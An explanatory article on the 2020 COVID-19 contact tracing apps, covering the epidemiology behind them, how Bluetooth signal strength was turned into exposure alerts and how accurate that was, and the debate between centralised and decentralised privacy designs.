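# What the 2020 contact tracing app rollouts reveal about deploying automated decision systems at population scale

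## What were contact tracing apps supposed to do?

A contact tracing app records which phones have been near each other. When a phone's owner tests positive for an infectious disease, the app warns people whose phones were nearby that they may have caught it. Governments released such apps during the COVID-19 pandemic, starting in 2020, and most used Bluetooth, a short-range radio, to detect other phones. Software worked out who had been exposed and should stay at home, with no official in between, so the rollouts are an early case of an automated system giving personal instructions to a large part of the public. They are a useful precedent now that companies offer AI agents, which take actions for a user over several steps, to millions of people.

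### Contact tracing and the reproduction number

Contact tracing, a practice much older than phones, means finding the people an infected person may have infected and asking them to test or isolate before they infect anyone else. In manual tracing, a health worker interviews the infected person, called the index case, asks for the names of everyone they have recently been near, and calls those people one by one. This method misses strangers the index case cannot name, such as someone in the next seat on a train, and the work grows with the epidemic.

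Any such measure is judged by its effect on the reproduction number, R, the average number of people each infected person infects. If R is 2, 100 cases lead to 200, which lead to 400. If R is below 1, each round of infections is smaller than the last and the epidemic shrinks. R0 is the value of R at the start of an epidemic, before people have built up immunity. Tracing lowers R by isolating people before they pass the virus on, so its effect depends heavily on when in the course of an infection people are contagious.

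In 2003, tracing and isolation worked with few additional measures against SARS, a related coronavirus that reached 28 countries and killed 774 of the 8,096 people with recorded cases. Christophe Fraser, an Oxford epidemiologist who helped to analyse that outbreak, attributes this largely to timing in *Witness Statement of Professor Christophe Fraser* (2025), a submission to the UK's public inquiry into the pandemic. He points out that most SARS transmission came from people who were already clearly ill, so health workers could identify a case and find the contacts in time to limit further spread.

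COVID-19 often spread before symptoms appeared. In *Quantifying SARS-CoV-2 transmission suggests epidemic control with digital contact tracing*, Ferretti, Wymant and colleagues (2020) examined 40 pairs of people in which one had very probably infected the other, and modelled how infectiousness changes over the course of an infection. They estimated R0 in the early Chinese epidemic at 2.0. People who had not yet developed symptoms accounted for about 0.9 of that and people with symptoms for 0.8. The rest came from people who never developed symptoms and from contaminated surroundings. The estimates were rough, with a range of 0.2 to 1.1 for the 0.9 figure, and Ferretti and colleagues concluded that "between one-third and one-half" of transmission happened before symptoms. By the central estimates, if every patient had isolated perfectly as soon as symptoms began, R would have fallen only to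 about 1.2 and the epidemic would have kept growing.

So tracers had to quickly reach contacts who felt fine. By the same estimates, half of all onward infections happened within five days of the source catching the virus, roughly the time symptoms took to appear. Ferretti and colleagues assumed that manual tracing took three days to notify contacts. In their model, that delay made control impossible, however many cases and contacts the tracers found. Kendall (2026), a member of the same Oxford team, recounts that with no delay, isolating about half of the cases and half of their contacts was enough to stop growth.

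### The Oxford proposal

Fraser had built a mathematical model of tracing for SARS in 2003 and returned to it for the new virus in February 2020. The first results were discouraging, for the reasons above. On 3 March, after reading news reports about smartphone apps in several Asian countries, the group thought of using phones to do the tracing. Fraser acknowledges that the idea was not new. A Cambridge group had made a "flu-phone" about a decade earlier, and the BBC had used a Bluetooth proximity app in a simulated pandemic in 2018. The Oxford group added an epidemiological argument for why an app was needed against this virus in particular. On 7 March Fraser and two colleagues presented this argument to NHSX, the unit responsible for digital technology in Britain's National Health Service (NHS). At the end of the meeting, which lasted about two hours, its chair, Matthew Gould, told them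 that NHSX would seek approval to build an app quickly.

The paper that followed in *Science* on 31 March contains a short formula for how well such an app can trace:

efficacy = (share of the population using the app)² × (chance that the app detects an infectious contact) × (reduction in a contact's infectiousness after a warning)

Uptake, the share of a population that installs an app and keeps it working, is squared because both people in an encounter need the app. At 60% uptake, the app covers at most 36% of encounters; at 30% it covers at most 9%, and at 15% only about 2%. Uptake therefore matters more than anything else in the formula.

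The number that the press remembered came a little later. The University of Oxford's *Digital contact tracing can slow or even stop coronavirus transmission* (2020), an announcement of 16 April, described simulations of a city of one million people with British demographics and phone ownership. The epidemic stopped if about 56% of the whole population used the app, which Fraser rounded to 60%. Several assumptions went into that figure:

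- People over 70, few of whom had smartphones, would stay shielded at home.
- Users would do what the app told them.
- Warnings would go out as soon as a user reported symptoms, and a negative test would later release the contacts. The app that England and Wales eventually launched waited for a positive test, which costs time.

The March paper also warned that if the faster growth then visible in Western Europe reflected a higher R0, isolation and tracing alone would need "near-universal app usage and near-perfect compliance".

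Because most children and very old people do not carry smartphones, 56% of the whole population is about 80% of smartphone users. The Oxford team had some reason to think this was possible, since 73.6% of British respondents to its surveys said they were likely to install such an app. Ackland and Ackland, who reviewed the Oxford papers for the British government's scientific advisers, doubted it. They put the required uptake at 75% and noted that reaching three-quarters of Android users would make the app more popular than Facebook.

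The simulations showed benefits at low uptake, but many journalists treated 56% or 60% as the minimum needed. Fortune (2020), for instance, suggested in May that the debates about the apps' design "may be moot", since the apps would make a big difference only if a large percentage of people used them. The April announcement had already estimated that even at low uptake, one infection would be averted for every one to two users. Runs published in May, at 14%, 28%, 42% and 56% uptake, showed fewer deaths at each higher level. The researchers told Quartz that an app could reduce spread with as little as 15% of the population using it. Linux Foundation Public Health (2020), an organisation promoting such apps, cited a model of Washington State in which 15% uptake cut infections by about 8% and deaths by about 6%.

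This is consistent with a formula that gives 2% at 15% uptake, because small cuts in R compound. If R is 2% lower, the tenth round of infection is about 18% smaller than it would have been. The 56% figure was the uptake at which the app, combined with the other measures in the simulation, would end the epidemic. Below that, the app slowed the epidemic down.

Ackland and Ackland reasonably questioned whether slowing the epidemic saves lives. They thought the simulated app merely prolonged it, because the graphs stopped before the slower curves had run their course. They granted that a vaccine would change this, but the model didn't include one. Vaccines arrived within the year, and Fraser later said the British app had helped through this delay, because people were vaccinated before they were infected.

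### One case, from meeting to alert

Suppose Maya and Tom, two strangers who both have the app, sit next to each other on a train for half an hour. That day, their phones only swap anonymous codes over Bluetooth, and each phone stores the other's code with the length of the encounter and the signal strength, which is a rough guide to distance.

Two days later Maya wakes with a fever, orders a test, gets a positive result and agrees to share it through the app. The system looks for phones that have stored Maya's codes and finds Tom's. In some countries a central server did this matching, and in others each phone did it for itself. Software then gives the encounter a risk score, which rises with closeness, duration and, in some apps, how infectious Maya probably was that day. If the score is above a set threshold, Tom's phone displays an alert without identifying Maya. In England in 2020, that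 alert meant a request to stay at home for up to 14 days.

For this to prevent an infection, six things have to go right: Maya has the app, Tom has it, the phones register the encounter properly, Maya gets a diagnosis in time, the alert goes out promptly, and Tom stays at home. The chances multiply, so if each step works 80% of the time, which would be a good rate for any of them, all six work about 26% of the time.

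### A decision without a human

None of this required machine learning, and most apps did not use it. The Oxford group had proposed a more sophisticated score that would have drawn on the physics of droplets and aerosols, distinguished indoor from outdoor meetings, added up repeated contacts and adjusted itself to data from the first weeks of use. After consulting Public Health England and others, the British team instead calibrated the app to the rule that human tracers were using, which defined a risky contact as one within two metres for at least 15 minutes. Fraser regards this as a missed chance to test and improve the rule.

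It was still an automated decision system, meaning software that turns data about a person into a decision or instruction without a human judging the case. No one looked at Tom's encounter before his phone displayed the instruction to stay in. A human tracer can ask whether there was a wall between two people. Bluetooth passes through walls far more easily than the virus does, so neighbours isolating in adjacent flats could register as contacts, as Ackland and Ackland pointed out. Ferretti and colleagues had foreseen that officials with better evidence might manually override the "algorithmic recommendations".

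Some systems did more than give advice. In China, an app linked to WeChat and Alipay, which almost everyone there uses, displayed a green, amber or red code that determined whether a person could enter public spaces or take public transport. An artificial intelligence algorithm reportedly assigned the colour.

### What counts as a wrong alert

A false positive is an alert that should not have gone out, and a false negative is an exposure that should have led to an alert but did not. Both definitions depend on when an alert should go out, and the simplest standard is whether the user was infected. The table applies this standard to invented numbers for 10,000 app users who passed near an infected person in one week.

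| | Infected | Not infected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received an alert | 60 | 940 | 1,000 |
| Received no alert | 40 | 8,960 | 9,000 |

Here there are 940 false positives and 40 false negatives. The positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are correct, is 60 out of 1,000, or 6%. The secondary attack rate, the share of traced contacts who are infected, is also 6%.

The two measures are equal here only because a "correct" alert means one sent to someone who was infected. Health authorities often counted an alert as correct if the encounter met the official definition of a close contact. If 700 of the 1,000 alerts followed a genuine 15 minutes within two metres, the positive predictive value by that definition is 70%. The secondary attack rate is still 6%, because most people who spend that long near an infected person do not catch the virus. Even an app that measured every distance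 perfectly could therefore send most of its alerts to uninfected people.

The invented 6% is close to the real rate. Fraser gives about 6% for people alerted by the NHS app in its first months, similar to the rate among non-household contacts found by human tracers. Ackland and Ackland had expected roughly 5% before launch. Their review calculates the share of false positives by subtracting R from the number of contacts, then dividing by the number of contacts. If someone meets 40 people and infects two of them, the other 38 quarantine unnecessarily, so the share is 95%. If R falls to 1, it rises to 97.5%, so a larger share of alerts are false positives as the epidemic comes under control.

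The alerts are still useful, because in the table an alerted person is more than 13 times as likely to carry the virus as someone who got no alert. Lowering the threshold would catch some of the 40 missed infections but add to the 940 people quarantining unnecessarily, so someone has to decide where to set it.

### How many people used them

In the latest count, *Digital pandemic preparedness*, a white paper by Kendall, Abeler-Dörner and Fraser (2026), reports that at least 90 countries had contact tracing apps, with an estimated 600 million users. Kendall says more than 80 countries adopted the Google-Apple system, the exposure notification function that the two companies built into Android phones and iPhones in 2020. Many of the apps appeared only after the first wave of infections and shortly before vaccines, according to *Researchers urge significant ‘peacetime’ investment in contact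 tracing apps*, the Oxford Martin School's November 2026 announcement of the white paper.

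## How did a phone judge that two people had been in close contact?

A phone measured how strongly the other phone's radio signal arrived, and for roughly how long, because it could not measure distance directly. Each health authority therefore had to choose a signal strength and a number of minutes to stand for the human tracers' usual rule of 15 minutes within two metres.

### From radio signal to minutes

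The apps used Bluetooth Low Energy, which nearly all modern phones have. Under the Google-Apple system, a phone broadcast a short message, or beacon, about four times a second. Each beacon contained the phone's current anonymous code and, in encrypted form, its transmission power. To save battery, phones listened only in short bursts. For *Google/Apple Exposure Notification Due Diligence*, computer scientists Douglas Leith and Stephen Farrell of Trinity College Dublin left two Android phones side by side for 24 hours and found gaps of 3.5 to 5 minutes between bursts. A 15-minute conversation might therefore produce only three or four readings.

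In each burst the phone measured the strength of the beacons it received. The system then worked out the attenuation, which is the amount of signal lost on the way:

attenuation = transmitted power − (received strength + correction for the phone model)

Attenuation is measured in decibels (dB), and every 10 dB of loss is a tenfold drop in power. When Leith and Farrell placed two Google Pixel 2 phones a metre apart, the transmitted power was −16 dB, the received strength −82 dB and the correction −4 dB, which gives an attenuation of 70 dB. Attenuation should in principle be higher when the phones are further apart.

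In the first version of the system, the national app supplied two limits, such as 55 dB and 63 dB, and got back three totals instead of individual readings: the minutes below the lower limit, between the two, and above the higher one. The health authority chose the limits, a weight for each band, and the number of weighted minutes that would trigger an alert.

### Tom's train journey under the German rule

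The published documentation of Germany's Corona-Warn-App for the summer of 2020 matched attenuation below 55 dB to a distance of less than 1.5 metres, 55–63 dB to 1.5–3 metres, and 73 dB to about 8 metres. The app ignored any pair of phones that had spent less than ten minutes together on a given day or whose attenuation averaged more than 73 dB.

Suppose the half-hour that Tom spent next to Maya came out as 12 minutes below 55 dB, 10 minutes between 55 and 63 dB, and 8 minutes above 63 dB, because she turned away for part of the journey. The German rule counted the first band in full, the second at half and the third not at all:

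12 + (10 × 0.5) + (8 × 0) = 17 weighted minutes

The app then adjusted for how infectious Maya probably was on the day of the journey. It had no record of when her symptoms began, so it based this estimate on the date she shared her result. Days shortly before that date got the highest level, 8, and days a week or more before it got 1. An average day got 5. If Maya shared her result three days after the journey, the journey fell on a level 8 day, and the total was 17 × 8/5, or about 27 minutes. That was over the 15-minute limit, so Tom got an alert.

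If she waited until the sixth day, the level dropped to 3 and the total to 17 × 3/5, or about 10 minutes. Tom then got no alert, even though he had sat beside the same person for the same half-hour.

According to the documentation, the measured times could be off by five minutes in either direction. A person standing between two phones, or a phone case that blocked the signal, could also make the phones seem twice as far apart as they were.

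Braband and Schäbe (2021), two German safety specialists, raised a more basic objection in *Risk Model of German Corona Warning App*. The app claimed to report a risk, but its result was "a weighted exposure time", measured in minutes, with no estimate of the chance of infection or of the harm that would follow. They added that many contacts shorter than five minutes fell between two scans and went unrecorded, however close they were. The criticism is fair, though human tracers also defined contact by time and distance, and their definition left out brief contacts too.

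### Why signal strength is a poor ruler

In open space, a radio signal loses three quarters of its power, or 6 dB, each time the distance doubles, so it is only 6 dB weaker at four metres than at two. Anything else that changes the signal by 6 dB has the same effect on the software's distance estimate as doubling or halving the distance.

Many things besides distance affect the strength of a Bluetooth signal. The human body absorbs radio waves at Bluetooth's frequency, so a phone in a back pocket may seem much further away than one in the hand. A phone's battery and other components affect the signal unevenly, so turning the phone can change the reading. Leith and Farrell had found earlier that small changes in orientation and absorption by the body could each shift the signal by up to 20 dB, which in open space would correspond to a tenfold change in distance. Walls, floors and furniture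 also reflect the signal, and metal reflects it strongly.

Phone models also differ in how strongly they transmit and receive. Google and Apple tried to compensate with the correction in the formula above, but they had measured only some models, in a single orientation, and estimated the rest from similar hardware. Later measurements improved the figures, but many Android models still had the lowest grade of "calibration confidence" in early 2022, according to *Bluetooth Low Energy (BLE) Data Collection for COVID-19 Exposure Notification* (Schiefelbein, Gervin and colleagues, 2022), a report from the MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a US government-funded research centre.

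### The Dublin tram and bus

In June 2020, Leith and Farrell tested the Google-Apple system on public transport, where manual tracing is weakest.

For the tram study, Leith and Farrell (2020), in *Measurement-based evaluation of Google/Apple Exposure Notification API for proximity detection*, gave seven volunteers Pixel 2 phones and seated them in a standard Dublin carriage. The volunteers browsed the internet for 15 minutes as commuters would. They then swapped seats and did it again, and then a third time, with two of the phones in trouser pockets. This produced data for 108 pairs of phone positions, about half of them within two metres. Leith and Farrell then applied the rules of three national apps to the data:

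| App | Minutes counted in full | Minutes counted at half | Alert above | Pairs within 2 m that triggered an alert | Pairs beyond 2 m that triggered an alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss | below 50 dB | 50–55 dB | 15 minutes | 0% | 0% |
| German | below 55 dB | 55–63 dB | 10 minutes | 9% | 9% |
| Italian | below 73 dB | none | 15 minutes | about 50% | about 50% |

According to the paper's abstract, the German rule triggered no alerts, but that result is for a 15-minute limit. The app's adjustment for infectiousness made its effective limit closer to ten minutes, and at ten minutes the rule produced the 9% in the table.

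The Italian rule flagged half of the genuine contacts, but it also flagged half of the other pairs. A Pixel 2 could no longer decode a beacon above about 75 dB of attenuation, so the rule's 73 dB limit included almost any phone within radio range. With a minimum duration of ten minutes, the rule flagged 80% of both the close pairs and the distant pairs. Leith and Farrell varied the limits and found no setting that did noticeably better than choosing passengers at random.

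Along the carriage aisle, attenuation rose as the phones moved from half a metre to 1.5 metres apart, then stayed flat until 2.5 metres. It jumped at three metres, where two carriages joined, and then fell as the phones moved further apart. The likely cause is reflection from the metal walls, floor and ceiling. Putting a different person in the same seat often changed the attenuation by 10 dB, more than enough to move a minute of exposure from one band to another.

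The test made it hard for the Swiss rule to trigger an alert. Each encounter lasted 15 minutes, the shortest that ought to count, so any time in the half-weight band would normally leave a pair short of the limit. A longer journey would have triggered more alerts, but because attenuation hardly depended on distance, many of the extra alerts would have gone to people sitting further away.

In *Measurement-based evaluation ... in a commuter bus*, Leith and Farrell (2021) tested five volunteers at a time on a stationary double-decker bus. All 60 pairs sat within two metres of each other for 15 minutes and should have triggered an alert, but the Swiss rule triggered none. A simpler rule that counted every minute with attenuation below 70 dB caught 5% of the pairs, or 8% if ten minutes was enough for an alert. Attenuation was about 75 dB at both 1.5 and 3.5 metres.

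Google changed its calibration on 13 June 2020, between the two sets of measurements. According to the formulas in the two papers, the same received signal gave an attenuation about 12 dB lower on the tram than it would have on the bus. The update would hardly have helped the Swiss rule on the bus. Shifting the Swiss limits by 12 dB would put them at about 62 and 67 dB on the old scale, and even a rule that counted every minute below 68 dB in full caught only 3.5% of pairs there.

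Both studies were small and used Android phones, almost all of one model. Leith and Farrell could not repeat them on iPhones because their method needed 34 queries for each pair of phones, and Apple allowed 15 a day. The bus study had no pairs more than two metres apart, so it can show missed contacts but not false alerts.

### Inside the closed code

Many health authorities published their apps' source code, but the part that measured distance and time belonged to Google and Apple, and neither company published it at first. For their *Due Diligence* paper, Leith and Farrell examined the Android version from the outside. They wrote an app that sent beacons in the official format, and repeatedly queried the system with different limits to reconstruct what it was recording.

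Phones send Bluetooth beacons on three radio channels, and the received strength can differ between them. The Google-Apple system apparently used readings from only one channel. With two phones half a metre apart, some orientations gave readings around −77 dB on one channel and −87 dB on another, and the system sometimes kept the weaker ones. In open space, a 10 dB drop makes a phone seem about three times further away. *Improving Proximity Classification for Contact Tracing using a Multi-channel Approach* (2022) recommends using the lowest attenuation of the three channels, since that reflects the clearest path between the phones.

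Phones also measured time imprecisely. Reported durations rose in jumps and could exceed the actual time, so 15 minutes together might appear as 20. Two five-minute meetings with a five-minute break between them also appeared as 20 minutes. This error tends to cause too many alerts, while choosing a weak channel tends to cause too few, and there is no reason to expect the two to cancel out in any particular encounter.

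Google could also change these calculations without public notice, as it did in June 2020 with an automatic calibration update that changed a Pixel 2's reported transmit power from −16 to −31 dB. After discussions with Leith and Farrell, Google updated its documentation to include the use of a single channel and more detail on how it calculated attenuation.

### Was public transport a special case?

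A tram's metal body may have affected the results of the Dublin studies, and there is some evidence that the system could have worked well elsewhere. In 2020 the Lincoln Laboratory team mounted mannequins on robotic platforms and covered them in foam that absorbed radio waves about as much as an adult body. They put phones in the mannequins' pockets and bags, moved the mannequins around a large hangar and tracked their positions with cameras. The 92 tests produced 196 sets of readings. With no body in the way, attenuation followed distance fairly well, though it still varied noticeably at any given distance. Bodies between the phones weakened the signal more than the choice of pocket or bag did. But a hangar is a favourable setting for radio signals, and people in a crowded room have bodies between them most of the time.

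The German developers had tested more ordinary situations before their launch. *Fraunhofer assists with the development of the Coronavirus Warning App* (2020), an announcement by one of the research institutes involved, describes simulated journeys on public transport, queues, restaurant meals and parties, with an optical system recording the true distances, but gives no error rates. In a later paper on the measurement campaigns, *Contact Tracing with the Exposure Notification Framework in the German Corona-Warn-App*, Meyer, Windisch and colleagues (2021) concluded that the best settings differed from one situation to another and used too much of the phone's resources to be practical. The general settings were a compromise between accuracy, reliability and energy use. So the authorities knew that a rule that worked well in restaurants might work poorly on trains, but the app could not detect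 which setting its user was in.

The problem was not limited to vehicles. *Inferring proximity from Bluetooth Low Energy RSSI with Unscented Kalman Smoothers* (Lovett, Briers and colleagues, 2020) used recordings that MIT had made of volunteers outdoors, indoors and sitting at a table. In 26 encounters the volunteers stayed within six feet of each other for 15 minutes, and in 19 they stayed at least ten feet apart. A method that estimated distance from each reading separately, much as the attenuation bands do, did no better than chance at telling the two groups apart. The sample was small and the method was only a stand-in for the national rules, but the settings were everyday ones, and the test left out distances between six and ten feet, which are the hardest to sort.

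### The Turing Institute's algorithm

Lovett and colleagues built a method that uses the whole sequence of readings. Suppose two people sit together for twelve minutes and the estimated distance is one metre, then eight, then one again. Judged separately, the middle reading would count as time spent far apart. But people in conversation rarely walk eight metres away and come straight back, so it is more likely that someone's body briefly blocked the signal.

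The tool is an unscented Kalman smoother, a version of a standard technique for tracking moving objects from noisy measurements. It combines the assumption that the distance between two phones usually changes gradually with a model of the range of signal strengths to expect at each distance. The smoother uses the readings before and after each moment to calculate a probability for every possible distance at that moment. It can also estimate the distance when no beacon arrived.

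The researchers built the signal model in two ways. In the first, they used known sources of noise. For example, they took calibration figures for 27 phone models, which make 729 combinations of sender and receiver, and weighted the combinations by how common each model was in Britain. They also assumed that phones spend about 87% of their time indoors and nearly five hours a day in a pocket or bag. In the second, they learned the relationship between signal and distance from recordings.

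Lovett and colleagues scored each version by the area under the curve (AUC), here the chance that the method rates a random close encounter as riskier than a random distant one. A perfect method scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. On the MIT recordings, the reading-by-reading method scored 0.5, the smoother with the noise model scored 0.823, and learned versions of the smoother scored between 0.538 and 0.756. But the learned versions did better than the noise model on recordings from Trinity College Dublin, so neither was clearly better. Most of the gain came from using the sequence of readings. The worst errors were missed contacts when someone was sitting with a phone in a pocket, and false contacts when the phone was in the hand.

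The smoother needed the readings in order, so it could not run on the band totals that the first version of the Google-Apple system supplied. The first NHS app had collected its own Bluetooth readings, and *Risk scoring calculation for the current NHSx contact tracing app* (Briers, Charalambides and Holmes, 2020) set out a score for it that used distance over time. The second app, launched in September 2020, had to use bands instead. According to BusinessCloud, a British trade publication, it sampled the signal every 3.6 minutes on average and sorted the time into "Close", "Medium" and "Far". Medium counted half as much as Close, and Far did not count.

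### A better score

In July 2020 Google and Apple announced a replacement, ExposureWindow mode, which divided encounters into windows of up to 30 minutes and gave the app the readings inside each one. On 29 October the second NHS app switched to this mode and to a distance estimate developed with the Turing Institute. According to the government's Healthtech Blog (2020), the timing of successive signals now helped to estimate changes in distance. The blog believed that no other app in the world had yet made the change.

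Slides from the Institute for Disease Modeling (2023) set out the resulting score, which multiplies three numbers for each 30-minute window:

- The time spent together.
- A weight for distance, which is 1 up to one metre and then falls with the square of the distance, to 0.25 at two metres.
- A weight for infectiousness, which is 2.5 from two days before the infected person's symptoms began until three days after, 1 for the next six days and 0 otherwise.

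Under this score, half an hour at two metres counts as much as seven and a half minutes at one metre, and there is no longer a sharp cutoff at two metres. The formula also had room for things the phone could not sense. Slides by the app's lead scientist, Briers (2021), *NHS COVID-19 app*, list a factor for context, such as being indoors or outdoors, and one for the user's own susceptibility, for instance after vaccination. The susceptibility factor was set to 1, so it had no effect.

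Most other countries kept attenuation bands but used them more sensibly. The new standard score had four bands, from "Immediate" to "Other", each with a weight between 0 and 2.5. *Risk score learning for COVID-19 contact tracing apps* (Murphy, Kumar and Serghiou of Google Research, 2021) describes how the app multiplied the minutes in each band by the band's weight, added up the results, and multiplied the sum by a weight for the infected person's infectiousness. The app then added up the scores of separate encounters.

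The old German rule could not adjust each encounter for how infectious the other person was, because the interface did not report encounters separately. The Corona-Warn-App's documentation gives the example of a passenger who spent 20 minutes one metre from a person at infectiousness level 8 and 20 minutes two metres from another at level 5. The old rule halved the time at two metres, added the two times together and adjusted the total for the more infectious person, which gave (20 + 10) × 1.6 = 48 minutes. Adjusting each encounter on its own gives 32 + 10 = 42 minutes. The old rule also pooled up to two weeks of encounters, whereas the later one added them up day by day.

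None of this settled where to put the limits. Schiefelbein and colleagues counted at least 12,500 sensible configurations even under the old score. Experts at a workshop for American health departments proposed two starting points for the new score. *Engineering and Implementation of SimAEN* (2021), a paper about a simulator of such apps, calls them the "Narrower Net", which sends fewer false alerts but misses more contacts, and the "Wider Net", which does the opposite.

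Murphy and colleagues proposed learning the weights from data showing which alerted users turned out to be infected. In their simulations, the learned settings beat a widely used set chosen by experts, and they adapted when the disease changed. But the researchers had no real records linking individual encounters to test results, so they simulated the users and infections. The settings also became harder to learn as a larger share of infections came from encounters that no phone had recorded.

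## Should contact records sit on a central server or on each phone?

The Google researchers had to simulate their data because the Google-Apple system, by design, never collects encounters in one place. In April 2020, European scientists and governments argued bitterly over whether a health authority should hold such records.

In both designs, phones swap codes that change every few minutes, and each phone keeps the codes it receives for about two weeks. The designs differ in what happens after a positive test. In a centralised design, Maya's phone uploads the codes it received from other people, including Tom's, and a server works out whose they are. In a decentralised design, her phone uploads data that lets other phones recognise the codes it sent, and every other phone checks whether it received any of them.

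### Matching on a server: BlueTrace and ROBERT

Singapore released the first centralised Bluetooth app, TraceTogether, in March 2020. It ran on BlueTrace, a protocol (a set of rules for exchanging data) that the government's technology agency had designed. Mishra and Marsiske (2020), in *Quick Security Evaluation Bluetrace*, a review for the European Commission, describe how it worked:

1. A user registered a phone number. The health authority assigned a random ID and kept a database linking the two.
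2. The authority's server sent the phone batches of temporary codes, one for every 15 minutes. Each code contained the user's ID and the times between which it was valid, encrypted with a single secret key that the authority held.
3. Phones near each other connected and swapped codes, and each phone logged what it received.
4. A user who tested positive could upload this log. The authority decrypted the codes and looked up the phone numbers, and its contact tracers rang the people concerned.

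Under BlueTrace, Tom would have got a call from someone who could ask him about the train journey. The app sped up human tracing but left the decision to a person.

ROBERT, the protocol behind the French app, uses a central server to decide automatically which users are at risk. Researchers at Inria, France's national computer science institute, designed it with a German Fraunhofer institute. *Centralized or Decentralized?* (Vaudenay, 2020) describes how it works. Vaudenay, a cryptographer at EPFL in Lausanne, became the best-known critic of the decentralised side. In ROBERT, the app registers under a pseudonym, and the authority may not store a phone number or anything else that identifies the user. The server generates the user's codes from the pseudonym with a secret key. After a user tests positive, their phone uploads the codes it received from other phones one by one over an anonymous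 channel, so that the server cannot tell that they came from the same person. The server uses its key to turn each code back into a pseudonym and adds the encounter to that user's risk score. Each phone regularly asks the server whether its user is at risk. If so, the server erases the user's data and they have to register again.

### Matching on the phone: DP-3T and the Google-Apple system

The main decentralised protocol was Decentralised Privacy-Preserving Proximity Tracing (DP-3T). A group of European researchers led by Carmela Troncoso, also at EPFL, published it on 3 April 2020 and revised it until late May. The final version is *Decentralized Privacy-Preserving Proximity Tracing* (Troncoso, Payer and colleagues, 2020).

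In its simplest form, each phone creates a secret random number, called a seed. Every day it replaces the seed using a hash function, a calculation that is easy to do and practically impossible to reverse:

today's seed = H(yesterday's seed)

The phone then generates each day's codes from that day's seed. If each code lasts 15 minutes, the phone needs 24 × 60 / 15 = 96 codes a day, which it broadcasts in random order. Without the seed, nobody can tell from the codes that two of them came from the same phone.

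When Maya tests positive, the health authority authorises her phone to upload one seed, from the first day she was contagious. The server publishes the seed with its date, and every phone downloads it. Tom's phone runs the same calculation to recreate all the codes Maya's phone has sent since that day, and checks its own log for them. If it finds any, it scores the encounter and decides whether to display an alert. After the upload, Maya's phone picks a new random seed, so nobody can use the published one to follow her from then on.

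The server does little more than publish case data for phones to download. Each case takes up 34 bytes, so on a day with 10,000 new cases every phone would download about 340 kilobytes. Troncoso and colleagues estimated that a phone's own log would take up about 6 megabytes, even if its user was near 100 other people in every 15-minute period for 14 days.

Google and Apple announced a very similar design that April. *SpreadMeNot* (2020) describes the early version, in which each phone derived its daily keys from a single tracing key. In the released version, each phone generates a new random key every day. Users who test positive upload the keys from their contagious days to a public database, where they are called "diagnosis keys". The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, calls the system "(mostly) decentralized". Like most such designs, it relies on a health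 authority to confirm diagnoses, which stops trolls from flooding it with false ones.

Google and Apple's fresh daily keys help protect Maya's privacy because each one links only a single day of her phone's broadcasts, whereas one published seed in DP-3T's simplest form links all of them from the whole contagious period. Troncoso and colleagues recommended a new key every two to four hours. They also designed a version that published only scrambled codes, which nobody could link. That version let users leave out periods they wanted to keep private, such as a Friday night, but needed larger downloads.

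### The case for a central server

A central server could provide the data that the Google researchers lacked. It would show how many contacts infected users had and how long the encounters lasted. If contacts later reported a positive test, it could also show which kinds of encounter had spread the virus. The health authority could then adjust the threshold. Because a server such as ROBERT's calculates the scores itself, a change would take effect at once, even for encounters already uploaded. The Oxford group had wanted an algorithm that learned in this way from its first weeks of use. An authority running a decentralised app can also send new settings to the phones, but it has no contact records it could use to work out which settings would catch more infections.

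Central records also make abuse easier to spot. The operator can limit how many accounts a person opens, notice a user who reports an implausible number of contacts, and audit suspicious cases. Finally, the server publishes nothing about infected users, so a stranger who collects codes with a Bluetooth receiver has no public list to compare them with.

Many of these benefits depend on the server holding detailed records, which ROBERT's designers deliberately limited. Its server receives each contact separately and anonymously, so it cannot count how many contacts one patient had or tell which patient exposed Tom. This also makes it harder to check for abuse. Vaudenay suggests rejecting reports with too many contacts, but concedes that ROBERT would need a way to count them without weakening privacy. BlueTrace kept more of the benefits because it gave its users less privacy.

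Troncoso and colleagues rejected the research argument because they thought an emergency was the wrong time to combine an untested technology with collecting new epidemiological data. They also pointed out that Bluetooth records cannot show who infected whom. That is true of any single encounter, but records of many thousands could still show how the chance of infection rises with time and closeness, which an authority needs to know to set a threshold.

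### A map of who met whom

The main objection to a central server is that its records amount to a map of people's social lives. Suppose 1% of an app's users test positive and upload their logs, and each has been near 30 other users. The server then holds records of up to 30% of all users, most of whom never had the virus. If Tom sat near one patient on Monday and another on Thursday, both meetings appear under his pseudonym. Pseudonyms give little protection, because someone who already knows part of the social network can match it to the map and identify the rest.

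The secret key creates another danger, because anyone who has it can decode any code that a Bluetooth receiver picks up, even if the person carrying the phone has never been near an infected user. Mishra and Marsiske describe a government placing cheap receivers at places of interest to check whether a particular opposition leader turns up, and an uploaded log exposing a whistleblower who had met a journalist. They spent only a day and a half on the review, but these problems follow directly from having one key and one database. They advised against deploying any centralised protocol. In Singapore, police later gained access to the contact data for criminal investigations.

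DP-3T's designers wanted to make such reuse technically impossible, since a law or a promise can change. Their server holds the seeds of infected users and nothing about whom they met, so a court or a minister has no contact records to demand from it. They also argued that the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, required governments to consider whether a design that used less data would do the same job, because it allows organisations to process only the personal data they need for each purpose. Decentralised apps still fell under the GDPR, however. *COVID-19 and Contact Tracing Apps* (Scantamburlo, Dewitte and colleagues, 2020) points out that even DP-3T's codes can be traced back to a person in some circumstances, which makes them personal data.

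DP-3T's analysis found ROBERT's anonymous uploads ineffective and concluded that the server could still reconstruct the map of users' contacts. Vaudenay called this claim exaggerated, arguing that an attacker would need to corrupt the server, control the communications network and do a lot of data mining, and would then get only the contacts between infected users and the people they had exposed. Both sides accepted that a determined state could do it, but they disagreed about how much weight to give an unlikely but very damaging attack. Vaudenay still concluded that decentralised systems had a clear advantage on the risk of tracking people.

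### Identifying infected users

Decentralised systems have the opposite weakness, because they publish data about the people who test positive. Vaudenay raised this in *Analysis of DP3T* (2020) on 8 April, five days after the protocol appeared.

Suppose Tom replaces the official app with one that records exactly when and where it receives each code. When Maya's key appears on the public list, his app matches it to a code it received on the train at 8.40. He may remember who was sitting beside him. If the key also matches a code from the office canteen at lunchtime, the infected person must have been in both places, which may leave only one candidate.

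Vaudenay also describes more organised attacks. A journalist could use a strong antenna to collect a celebrity's codes from a distance. A group of vigilantes could pool their logs. His later paper adds a hotel that records guests' codes at check-in, and a camera with a Bluetooth receiver attached, for which a working demonstration already existed. In each case the attacker only listens and downloads a public list, so nobody can detect the attack.

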